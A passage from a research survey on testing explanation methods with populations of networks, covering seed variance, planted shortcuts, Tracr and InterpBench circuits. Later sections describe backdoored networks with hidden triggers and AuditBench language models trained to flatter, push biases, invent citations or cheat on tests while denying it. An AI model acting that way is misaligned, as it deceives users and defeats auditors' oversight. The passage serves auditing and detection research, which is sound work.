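Even when two networks differ only in their optimizer, part of the difference between their maps may be due to chance. With another random seed, the difference might have been larger, smaller or reversed. Measuring this effect requires training the same configuration more than once, which Unterthiner and colleagues deliberately didn't do.

### Why each configuration has only one seed

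Their reason was to avoid leakage between training and test sets, a concern unrelated to explanations. To find out whether weights reveal accuracy, they trained a predictor on some of the networks and tested it on the rest. If they had trained every configuration with three seeds, a random split could have put two of the three networks in the training set and the third in the test set. The predictor could then have scored well by recognizing the configuration from the weights and repeating the accuracy of the other two networks. This worry is realistic, since Eilertsen and colleagues could infer many training choices from weights alone.

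Unterthiner and colleagues suspected leakage in work by Jiang and colleagues (2019) on predicting the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. Jiang and colleagues used three seeds per configuration and did not keep the three networks together when splitting the collection. Unterthiner and colleagues found that the variance of the gap was about $10^{-5}$ between networks that differed only in their seed and about $10^{-3}$ between all networks. These correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3 and 3 percentage points, so anyone who knew the gap for one seed could closely predict it for the other two.

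Keeping all the seeds of a configuration on the same side of the split would also have prevented leakage. But with the same amount of computation, training three seeds per configuration would have allowed only 10,000 configurations per dataset instead of 30,000, and a predictor of accuracy probably benefits more from varied configurations than from repeated seeds.

The missing repeats are a loss for research on explanations. The variance between seeds in the older collection is small, but that variance is in a single number per network, and explanations may vary much more.

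### One seed for the whole zoo

Unterthiner and colleagues write that each configuration has one seed, which leaves open whether all configurations share it. Karimi and colleagues write that the seed was "fixed throughout". *dnn predict accuracy*, the documentation of the released files, supports this by describing the random seed column as "always 42".

The networks still didn't all start with the same weights, since the type and variance of the initial weights differ between configurations. But two networks that differ only in their optimizer should have started from identical weights. This makes the comparison between them cleaner without removing the role of chance. Let $Z_{h,s}$ be some outcome, such as the saliency of one pixel, for configuration $h$ and seed $s$. We can write it as

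$$Z_{h,s} = \mu + a_h + b_s + c_{h,s},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_h$ is the effect of the configuration averaged over seeds, $b_s$ is the effect of the seed averaged over configurations, and $c_{h,s}$ is the luck of that particular run. If two configurations share seed 42, the difference between their outcomes is

$$(a_h - a_{h'}) + (c_{h,42} - c_{h',42}).$$

When two configurations share seed 42, the seed's general effect $b_{42}$ cancels in the difference between their results, but the random variation specific to each run remains. If the configurations had different seeds, the difference would also include $b_s - b_{s'}$. In either case, one run per configuration is not enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the settings and how much from chance.

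Averaging over thousands of networks reduces the effect of random seeds, and would reduce it more if every configuration had its own seed. Differences due to seeds would then mostly cancel in a comparison between 10,000 Adam networks and 10,000 SGD networks. With a shared seed, some may remain. For example, seed 42 might produce an order of images that happens to suit SGD, which could give thousands of SGD networks the same advantage. This advantage is probably small, but the zoo has no networks trained with a second seed to check it.

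Karimi and colleagues ask in their abstract how random initialization influences explanations. The zoo can show only the effects of the type and variance of the initial weights, because no two of its networks differ only in their random seed.

The zoo gives a rough upper limit on how much luck affects accuracy. Luck that varies haphazardly from one configuration to the next can't be predicted from the hyperparameters, so it can explain at most the 6 to 8 percent of the variation in test accuracy that they left unexplained. Researchers could calculate a similar limit for saliency maps by predicting each pixel's score from the hyperparameters. The limit would be imprecise, because some of the unexplained variation would come from the predictor's errors, and it would miss any luck that affects similar configurations alike.

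### Splitting the variance

With several seeds per configuration, we can split the variance of an outcome into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_h\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid h]\big)}_{\text{between configurations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\operatorname{Var}(Z \mid h)\big]}_{\text{within configurations}}.$$

The first part is the variance of the configurations' averages, and the second is the average variance between seeds of the same configuration. The invented numbers below give the saliency of a cat's ear for two configurations that differ only in the optimizer.

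| Seed | Adam | SGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two averages are each 0.1 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between configurations is 0.01. The variance between seeds is about 0.0067 for Adam and 0.0267 for SGD, with an average of about 0.0167. The total variance is about 0.0267, of which the optimizer accounts for 37.5 percent and the seeds for 62.5 percent.

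If we had trained both configurations only with seed 1, we would have concluded that SGD makes the ear more important, although the averages suggest the opposite. The average difference of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.15, so three seeds are too few to be confident that the optimizer matters.

Chance also inflates the distances that Karimi and colleagues use. The squared differences for the three seeds are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, which average about 0.087, but the squared difference between the two averages is 0.04. More than half of the average squared distance therefore comes from random variation between runs. If changing the seed alters maps much more than predictions, this extra distance adds noise mainly to the effects on maps, which would lower their correlation with the effects on predictions.

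### Retrained networks in 2021

An early study found that explanations can change when accuracy hardly does. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks with the same architecture and data, changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate. They used MNIST and 77,483 chest X-rays, in which the networks had to detect edema, a build-up of fluid. They explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients and with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

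To compare two networks, they computed explanations from both for the same images. They then trained a logistic regression, which is a simple classifier, to tell which network each explanation came from. If $M_{ab}$ is its accuracy for networks $a$ and $b$, the consistency over $\alpha$ comparisons is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\big|M_{ab} - 0.5\big|.$$

The consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess, with an accuracy of 0.5, and 0 if it is always right. Across pairs drawn from four MNIST networks with different seeds, the classifier was right 97.3 to 97.9 percent of the time, so the consistency was about 0.05.

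The table shows SHAP results when only the seed changed. A support vector machine (SVM) is an older type of classifier without layers, and an ensemble combines the outputs of several networks.

| Model | Data | Mean accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with two convolutional layers | MNIST | 99.2% | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | 99.5% | 0 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | 99.1% | 0.23 |
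| SVM | MNIST | 94.2% | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.5% | 0.33 |

The two-layer network's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.04 percentage points across seeds, but its explanations from different seeds were easy to tell apart. The SVM's accuracy varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points, but its explanations were nearly indistinguishable. Stable accuracy is therefore poor evidence of stable explanations. Changing the order of the images or the dropout rate gave similarly low scores for the networks.

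The abstract contrasts a consistency of about 33 percent for neural networks with 94 percent for kernel methods, the family that includes SVMs, but the first figure comes from the X-rays and the second from MNIST. On MNIST alone, the gap is wider, because the networks and ensembles scored between 0 and 0.22 overall. The SVM's high score is also less impressive than it seems, because training a standard SVM has a single best solution, so the seed can change little.

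These scores are better at showing whether explanations differ than how much they differ. Suppose one network's map is always slightly brighter in one corner. The classifier could learn to identify the network from that corner every time, and the consistency would be 0 even if a doctor saw no difference between the maps. Watson and colleagues chose a sensitive measure to detect small changes, so a low score alone doesn't mean that a doctor would find two networks' explanations contradictory. They also made only 2 to 12 comparisons per architecture. The score on X-rays may be higher because all the DenseNets started from pretrained weights and so had less room to diverge.

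Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the networks rather than the explanation methods. Consistency correlated only weakly with two measures of explanation quality (0.4 and −0.3), and they reason that if the explanations are faithful, the networks must differ. That assumes a lot, and weak correlations across a few architectures don't establish that the explanations are faithful. Their comparison of the networks' internal activity is better evidence. In MNIST networks trained with different seeds, the final layers were similar but the convolutional layers were very different. The networks had apparently reached similar answers in different ways, and faithful explanations should reflect that.

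### Two hundred language models per dataset

In a more recent study, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) used many more retrained models and measured how strongly the explanations agreed. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on English texts and CamemBERT on French ones, training 200 models on each dataset with identical hyperparameters and different seeds. The seed controlled the order of the texts, the units that dropout switched off, and the initial weights of the final classifying layer. The other weights started at their pretrained values in every run.

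They then kept only models whose accuracy on the test set did not differ significantly, and only texts that all of those models labeled the same way. All the explanations of a text therefore account for the same label. But this selection leaves out texts on which the models disagree, so the results may understate how much explanations vary in ordinary use.

For each text and model, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score back through the layers and gives each word or word fragment a share. LRP involves no random sampling, so differences between explanations can't come from noise in the method. If $e_i$ is the list of scores from model $i$, the stability over $m$ models is

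$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\operatorname{corr}\Big(e_i,\ \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}e_j\Big).$$

Each explanation is correlated with the average of all the others. This correlation is higher than the typical correlation between two individual models' explanations, because averaging removes much of the random variation from one side of the comparison. If every pair of explanations has the same correlation $r$ and the scores have equal spread, the stability approaches $\sqrt{r}$ as the number of models grows. A stability of 0.7 then means that two individual models' explanations have a correlation of only about 0.5. The study does not include this conversion.

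The first experiment tested the effect of context with 10,000 ten-word sentences, each classified by whether it contained the name "John" or "James". A second dataset had the same sentences with their words shuffled. Loncour and colleagues selected 100 equivalent models for each dataset, all with perfect test accuracy, and compared the explanations of 80 texts. With the words in order, the explanations were almost perfectly stable and gave high relevance only to the name. Shuffling lowered the stability slightly, and the difference was significant for all but one text.

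The second experiment replaced "James" with a random word, so the class depended only on whether the text contained "John". The models could still learn the task perfectly, but stability fell to around 0.7 for the class without "John". LRP can only score words that are in the text, and this class was defined by a missing word. The remaining agreement seems to have come partly from position, since words near the beginning, the end and the replaced word had the highest average relevance.

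The third experiment compared two realistic tasks. Classifiers distinguished astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts with 99.8 percent accuracy, and news from opinion in press articles with about 96 percent. Explanations were more stable for the abstracts, which Loncour and colleagues attribute to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary. Stability also differed between news and opinion articles.

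They conclude that the task matters most, the class less and the context least. The first two experiments each isolate a single change, so their results are convincing for these artificial sentences. The evidence for ranking the task first is weaker, because the press articles were in French, were tested with a different pretrained model and were more than twice as long on average as the abstracts. Any of these differences could have lowered the stability.

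### Which collection can answer which question

How seeds are assigned determines what a zoo can reveal about chance. The table compares five designs.

| Design | What it can measure | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| One run per configuration, same seed for all | Average effects of settings under that seed | Variation between seeds |
| One run per configuration, each with its own seed | Average effects of settings over many seeds | How much of the remaining variation is luck |
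| One configuration, many seeds | Variation between seeds for that configuration | Effects of settings |
| Several new seeds for each configuration | Variation between and within configurations | Whether a given seed affects all configurations alike |
| The same several seeds for every configuration | Variation between and within configurations, and whether a seed has a general effect | That general effect for seeds outside the chosen few |

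The Small CNN Zoo follows the first design, and the 200 models that Loncour and colleagues fine-tuned on each dataset follow the third. Schürholt and colleagues released MNIST populations with each of the last three. Their thousand networks that differ only in their seed are best for describing the full range of maps that one configuration can produce, because a few very unusual maps would be easy to miss with ten seeds. But these networks can't be used to test whether a high dropout rate, for example, makes maps more sensitive to the seed.

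Answering that question requires a population with several networks, trained from different seeds, for each of the 256 combinations of settings. Averaging over ten seeds per combination reduces the variance due to the seed to a tenth. Researchers can also compare the variation between seeds at the low and high dropout rates. Using the same ten seeds for every combination also helps in comparing optimizers, because each Adam network then has a matching SGD network with the same seed and otherwise identical settings. Any effect of the seed that the two networks share cancels in the comparison.

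Researchers could also add repeat runs to the Small CNN Zoo, since the settings of every network are public. Retraining the 300 most accurate networks for one dataset with five new seeds each would take 1,500 runs, a twentieth of the original number. If maps from the same configuration differed nearly as much as maps from different configurations, most of the distance between maps in the top bucket would be due to chance. Some of the retrained networks would probably fall outside the top 1 percent, because the original networks got there partly through a lucky run with seed 42.

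## Populations in which the right explanation is known

Training a configuration repeatedly shows how much its explanations vary, and a zoo with random settings shows how closely explanations follow predictions. Neither can show that an explanation is correct. Suppose someone mirrors every Grad-CAM map from left to right. The mirrored map highlights the right side of the image whenever the original highlights the left, so if Grad-CAM is correct, the mirrored method is wrong about almost every image. Yet it would have obtained exactly the same results as Grad-CAM in the study by Karimi and colleagues. If $\Pi$ is the mirroring, then for any two maps $a$ and $b$,

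$$\|\Pi a - \Pi b\|^2 = \|a-b\|^2,$$

because both maps have their pixels rearranged in the same way. All the kernel distances stay the same, and so do the treatment effects and correlations calculated from them. Using more seeds or another 30,000 networks would not expose the error.

Judging the maps by eye can lead to what *AttributionLab* (2023) calls confirmation bias, because a plausible map can still be wrong. To test whether a map is correct, researchers need networks that were trained or built to rely on known features.

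### Planting a shortcut

If every photograph of one bird species has a watermark, a network trained to distinguish that species from another might still recognize the birds and ignore the watermark. An attribution map that highlights the bird would then be right. To address this problem, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, kept each label with probability $r$ and otherwise flipped it, then altered the images according to the new labels. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the species is unrelated to the new label, so a network with nearly perfect accuracy must rely on the alteration.

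A network is unlikely to score well by luck. Each pair of species had 200 test images, so a network that guessed would reach 60 percent accuracy about 0.3 percent of the time and 95 percent accuracy with a probability of around $10^{-44}$.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with the ResNet-34 architecture, each on a random pair of similar species and one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Each alteration affected only part of the image. They analysed the 70 percent of networks that exceeded 95 percent accuracy. If $s_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$, the score of a map is the share of its total saliency inside the region $R$ where alterations can occur:

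$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

The region counts even in images without the alteration, because a missing watermark is evidence for the other class.

A correct map should score close to 100 percent, but none of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did so consistently. SHAP was best, averaging 69 percent for regions that covered 40 percent of the image. A random map would score about 40 percent on such regions, so SHAP was roughly halfway between chance and a perfect score. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead a user about the reason for a negative prediction.

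They also trained 120 networks with $r$ between 0.5 and 1, where a network can use both the bird and the alteration. There is no single correct share in this case, but Shapley values set a minimum. Let $a_O$ be the accuracy that the original features allow on their own. For a perfect classifier, adding the alteration raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1 if it comes first, and from $a_O$ to 1 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains:

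$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - a_O)\big].$$

Dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of $1.5 - a_O$, which is at least $1.5 - r$ because $a_O$ cannot exceed $r$. With $r = 0.8$, the alteration should receive at least 70 percent of the saliency. Many of the maps gave it less. Even SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, followed the expected trend only for watermarks.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same approach to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached more than 97 percent accuracy. Attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a review, but only 8.6 percent of the total attention weight fell on articles, which made up 7.9 percent of the words. The weights may still have reflected the articles' importance,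 because the network mixes information between words before it applies the weights, so a high weight on a neighbouring word may pass on information about the article.

Some earlier benchmarks did not ensure that networks had to use the planted feature. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared maps from networks trained to give the same features different importance. Zhou and colleagues object that a network meant to use an object in the foreground could have relied entirely on the background, which also predicted the label. They also retrained a network from a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues in which the background was supposed to be the only correct explanation. The network was highly accurate when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal.

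### Rules that involve several objects

A watermark is a single feature in one place, but a network may combine several features. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) tested this case with black images of 64 by 64 pixels that could contain three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. Any of the three could be absent, which gives 12 kinds of image. They labelled the images by seven different rules and trained a convolutional network on each rule. A single object determines the class under the two simple rules, while the five complex rules involve several objects. For example, the class may be positive only if both boxes are present.

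Kim and colleagues tested a network on new images of each kind to verify that it had learned the rule. Because they could generate pairs of images that differed in one object, they could check which objects changed the prediction. They then measured how much of a map's saliency fell on the relevant and irrelevant objects. A method succeeded if the relevant objects received more than half of the total.

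Under the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did not. The gradient method had passed the 2018 sanity check, so passing that check doesn't guarantee a correct map. Under the complex rules, every method scored lower. Integrated Gradients barely met the threshold on average, and Grad-CAM dropped further. With one exception, no method succeeded on every kind of image for any complex rule. The Integrated Gradients maps highlighted nearly all the objects, so a user could not have inferred the rule from them.

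One of the complex rules required the network to use the letter when the large box was absent and ignore it when the large box was present. Most methods succeeded on images with only the small box and a letter, but all failed clearly when the large box was present. We would expect this pattern if the maps highlighted the letter whether or not the network used it.

The comparison between methods is less fair. If the black background pixels have the value zero, any method that multiplies the gradient by the image gives them no saliency. The plain gradient lacks this advantage. It can correctly give saliency to a black pixel beside a box because lighting up that pixel would change the score, but the benchmark counts that saliency as misplaced. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case scores of all methods were far below the threshold,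 even under the simple rules.

Knowing the rule also doesn't always determine the correct map. Under another rule, an image with the small box is negative if it lacks the large one. Under the benchmark, the map should highlight the small box, but the absence of the large box matters just as much. The large box could have appeared anywhere, so no region of the image represents its absence.

### Planting a trigger

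A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph. Unlike an ordinary shortcut, it leaves the network's behaviour on normal images intact. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions to check: the network should assign images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, and it should still classify clean images correctly. Running the network on the same photograph with and without the trigger then shows that the added pixels changed its answer.

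A map for the chosen class should concentrate on the trigger, so the share of saliency inside the trigger region can again serve as the score. Their platform includes a tool for comparing attribution maps, which could show how the maps of a clean network and its altered counterpart differ. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), maps from backdoored networks often concentrate sharply on the trigger, and detecting backdoors this way works best when the trigger has a distinct location or statistical trace. If the trigger is a faint tint over the whole photograph, the trigger region is the entire image, and every map gets a perfect score.

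Populations of backdoored networks also allow a different test, of explanations that describe the whole network. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a meta-model, a network that takes another network's weights as input, on about 4,000 clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. It detected backdoors with over 99 percent accuracy when the triggers came from the same distribution as in training, and had "some success" with other kinds of trigger. On an earlier dataset, *MLDS* (2021), ordinary classifiers could separate clean from backdoored networks by their weights for four of five types of network, with 800 training examples per class.

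These studies label each network only as "clean" or "backdoored", so high accuracy doesn't show that the meta-model found the backdoor's mechanism. It may instead detect a side effect of the training that inserted the backdoor. Kinds of trigger not seen in training are a better test, and the reported success on them was limited.

### Building a network from a program

Researchers can also write the algorithm themselves. *Tracr*, released in 2023, compiles short programs in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. RASP's operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so researchers know which part carries out each step. The programs perform tasks such as sorting a list or checking whether parentheses match.

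This makes verification easy but produces odd networks in which most weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow known programs. Of the 86 they released, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified algorithm that earlier researchers proposed for a language task.

Gupta and colleagues trained their networks by swapping internal values between two runs. Suppose a program computes $(a+b) \times c$, and one part of the network should store the sum. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 9. For (4, 5, 1), the stored sum is 9. If we copy that sum into the first run, the program returns $9 \times 3 = 27$, so the network should return 27 too. Training penalizes it for any other answer. An older version of the method used only this kind of swap, and parts of the network that the program doesn't use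 sometimes affected the output. Gupta and colleagues also swapped the values of those parts and penalized any change in the output. They trained until the networks gave the correct output under both kinds of swap on all validation examples.

An explanation of such a network is a circuit, a list of the connections that carry out the task. Methods that search for circuits rank the connections. A method's score is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so a random ranking scores 0.5. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had shown little difference. A gradient-based method that uses Integrated Gradients did about as well as ACDC, but its simpler version did poorly.

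Even in these populations, the right explanation is not completely certain. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the output of unused parts with an average value changed nothing, but replacing it with zero affected the results. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

Compiled networks can also provide training data for meta-models. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* reports that Langosco and colleagues trained meta-models to write RASP code from a compiled transformer's weights. Because the original program is available, researchers can compare the meta-model's output with it.

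| What researchers plant | How they verify it | How they score an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | Accuracy above what the other features allow | Share of saliency on the shortcut |
| A rule about several objects | Correct answers for every combination of objects | Share on relevant and irrelevant objects |
| A trigger | The chosen class with the trigger, correct classes without it | Share on the trigger, or correct detection of the backdoor |
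| A program | Swapped internal values have the predicted effects | Ranking of true connections above false ones |

### Hidden behaviours in language models

The newest populations of this kind include large language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. The main set is based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it, which gave four models per behaviour.

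To check that the planting had worked, they ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour and had another language model score the responses. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the model's behaviour was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Its best tool, in which an auxiliary model generated many texts for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped on some models. In one case, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 by revealing features related to AI regulation. Averaged over all models, though, none of these tools matched the best prompting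 tools.

The way Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training against confessions. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark that used only the easiest group would have made several tools look much more useful than they were.

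These success rates depend on the agent as well as the tools. For a model that cheats on programming tests, sparse autoencoders found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Unlike with *InterpBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues know what each *AuditBench* model does but not which internal computations produce it, so a correct guess about the behaviour can't confirm an account of the mechanism.

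### Are planted features too easy to find?

Planted features are often stronger and simpler than features learned from ordinary data, so explanation methods may do better on networks with known explanations than in real use. Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct the triggers of toy backdoors in language models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity.

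One reply is that an easy test is still useful if we pay attention mainly to the failures. A map that misses the only feature a network uses has failed, however simple that feature is. Kim and colleagues call their scores a rough "optimistic upper bound" on performance in real settings, and Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that cannot find the circuits in their small networks will not work on the largest language models.

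This reply is mostly right, but planting can also make a method look worse than it is. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. This may explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly, and those methods might do better on ordinary networks. A failure is therefore most convincing when it recurs across different ways of planting the answer. For example, the failures Kim and colleagues found on complex rules recurred when they switched to two larger architectures.

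Researchers can also make the features harder to find. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible their alterations were and found that SHAP did better on larger watermarks. Users most need help with faint watermarks, which they would not notice themselves.

Another approach is to let the network find its own solution and make that solution readable. *Learning Transformer Programs* introduced a modified transformer that learns from examples and can then be converted automatically into a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from trained transformers without that modification. It reports that transformers that still work on inputs longer than those in training can implement simple algorithms. So at least some learned solutions are as simple as planted ones, but these results come from algorithmic tasks and are weak evidence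 about networks trained on photographs.

### What each kind of population can detect

In a known-answer population, researchers control what the networks learn, usually with only a few training recipes, whereas in a zoo with random settings they control how the networks train without knowing what they learn. The two kinds of population therefore detect different failures in explanation methods.

| | Zoo with random settings | Known-answer population |
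|---|---|---|
| What researchers control | Hyperparameters | The feature, behaviour or program |
| What they measure | How explanations vary with settings and predictions | How well explanations match the known answer |
| Mirrored maps | Not detected | Detected, unless the feature is symmetrical |
| Maps that ignore the predicted class | Detected if the networks disagree on the class | Detected if different classes depend on different features |
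| Maps that change with the optimizer for no good reason | The change is detected, but not whether it is justified | Detected only if the optimizer varies |
| Maps that fail only on subtle natural features | May appear as unexplained variation | Not detected |

A combined design would cover more of these failures. Researchers could take two classes of images, randomize the labels, add a watermark to one side of each image with a positive label, and train thousands of small networks with randomly drawn hyperparameters. They would keep only the networks with near-perfect accuracy, which must all rely on the watermark. If maps from the Adam networks then put 80 percent of their saliency in the watermark's region and maps from the SGD networks put 60 percent there, the difference could not be due to the SGD networks relying on the animal instead. Because the networks were selected by accuracy,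 the researchers would still have to compare networks that match on the other settings before attributing the difference to the optimizer. But the low scores would be errors whatever their cause, which no comparison in the Small CNN Zoo can establish.

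## What carries over to larger models

Networks in the Small CNN Zoo have 4,970 parameters, while the networks people need explained usually have millions or billions. No study has measured how well findings about saliency maps carry over from this zoo to larger networks. Unterthiner and colleagues did measure this in 2020 for a simpler property, accuracy.

### Predicting the accuracy of other networks

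For each dataset, they trained a predictor on 15,000 networks and tested it on the rest. The best one was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It received 56 numbers per network, namely the mean, the variance and five percentiles of the weights in each of the four layers, and the same for the biases. They scored the predictions with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (T_i - F_i)^2}{\sum_i (T_i - \bar T)^2},$$

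where $T_i$ is the test accuracy of network $i$, $F_i$ is the prediction and $\bar T$ is the average accuracy. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect predictions give 1. The predictor scored between 0.984 and 0.993, depending on the dataset.

Unterthiner and colleagues then applied each predictor, unchanged, to networks trained on the other datasets. The predicted accuracies were often far off. Most MNIST networks exceed 60 percent accuracy, for example, which no CIFAR-10 network in the zoo does. But the predictors still ranked the networks fairly well, as measured by Kendall's τ. This statistic looks at every pair of networks and counts the pairs that the predictor puts in the right order ($C$) and in the wrong order ($D$):

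$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$. On new networks from the same dataset, τ was between 0.85 and 0.93, so the predictors ordered about 93 to 97 percent of the pairs correctly. On other datasets, τ was between 0.60 and 0.80, so they ordered 80 to 90 percent correctly.

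A harder test used 216 ResNets with 32 layers, from the collection by Jiang and colleagues, trained on colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The best reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images and 93 percent on the test set. Because the ResNets have more layers than the zoo's networks, the predictor could use only the 14 numbers that describe the last layer. This restriction had already lowered its $R^2$ on the small CIFAR-10 networks to 0.941. The table gives the results for three widths of ResNet, with 72 networks each.

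| Width | τ with test accuracy | Pairs in the right order | τ with training accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.28 | 64% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2× | 0.59 | 80% | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 4× | 0.32 | 66% | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The baseline is the τ between the ResNets' training and test accuracies. Anyone who trains a network can measure its training accuracy, and at every width, training accuracy would have ranked the ResNets better than the predictor did.

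Unterthiner and colleagues describe all the correlations as significantly above zero, but the evidence for two of the widths is thin. Jiang and colleagues trained each configuration with three seeds, so the 72 networks of each width represent only 24 configurations. If networks that differ only in their seed are nearly interchangeable, random guessing would give τ a standard deviation of about 0.15. The two widths' values of 0.28 and 0.32 would then be only about two standard deviations above zero. The study does not include this estimate.

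The networks' ranking by accuracy carried over much better than their exact accuracies, and it carried over better to new datasets than to a new architecture. These figures do not measure how well explanations carry over, because accuracy is a single number that researchers can check against labelled images, whereas a saliency map has hundreds of values and usually no known correct answer.

### What might not carry over

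The zoo's networks are so narrow that ten classes share the 16 grids of the last convolutional layer, and most grids have to serve several classes. A standard ResNet18 has 512 such grids, so each class could rely on grids that hardly affect the others, and its maps for "cat" and "dog" could differ much more than in the zoo. Karimi and colleagues found that maps follow predictions only loosely, but part of this weak link may come from the small size of the networks. However, the link could also be weaker in deep networks, whose gradients resemble noise, as Binder and colleagues pointed out, because noisier maps should follow predictions less closely.

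The zoo's networks don't overfit, which limits what they can show about maps for training images. A large network may have memorized a training photograph by an accidental detail, such as a scratch in the corner, and a faithful map would highlight the scratch. Overfitting can also upset a pattern found in small networks. Training and test accuracy are almost the same in the zoo, so a predictor can learn to predict either. They differ more in the widest ResNets, where the predictions matched training accuracy (0.50) better than test accuracy (0.32). Similarly, if maps changed with accuracy in the zoo, we couldn't tell which of the two accuracies mattered.

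The main risk of using a single architecture is that rankings of explanation methods may not carry over to others. In the zoo, Grad-CAM has an exact link to the class score because the networks end with global average pooling and one dense layer. The link also holds for ResNets, which end the same way, but not for older designs that end with several dense layers. Vision transformers differ more, because they cut an image into patches and use attention, in which each patch gathers information from the others. They have no final convolutional layer, so researchers must decide what should replace its grids in Grad-CAM, and the method's rank could depend on that decision.

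Batch normalization threatens a different kind of finding. During training, it rescales each filter's output using the average and spread of that output over a batch of images. After training, the rescaling is a fixed multiplication and addition for each filter, so *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) represents it by two numbers per filter. Saliency methods can therefore handle a finished network with batch normalization like any other.

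But batch normalization changes what the hyperparameters do. As Han and colleagues explain, multiplying the weights that enter a normalized layer by a positive constant leaves its output unchanged. The variance of the initial weights, which differs by a factor of up to 500 between networks in the zoo, would then not affect the outputs at the start of training, only the size of each update relative to the weights. Any effect of this variance on the zoo's maps is therefore a poor guide to networks with batch normalization, which include most modern convolutional networks.

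### Whether larger networks are easier to explain

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give two reasons to hope that explanation methods work better on larger networks. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people, perhaps because they use similar features. Larger networks also have more units, so they have less need to use one unit for several unrelated features. A unit here is usually one output channel of a layer, like one of the 16 grids in the zoo's networks.

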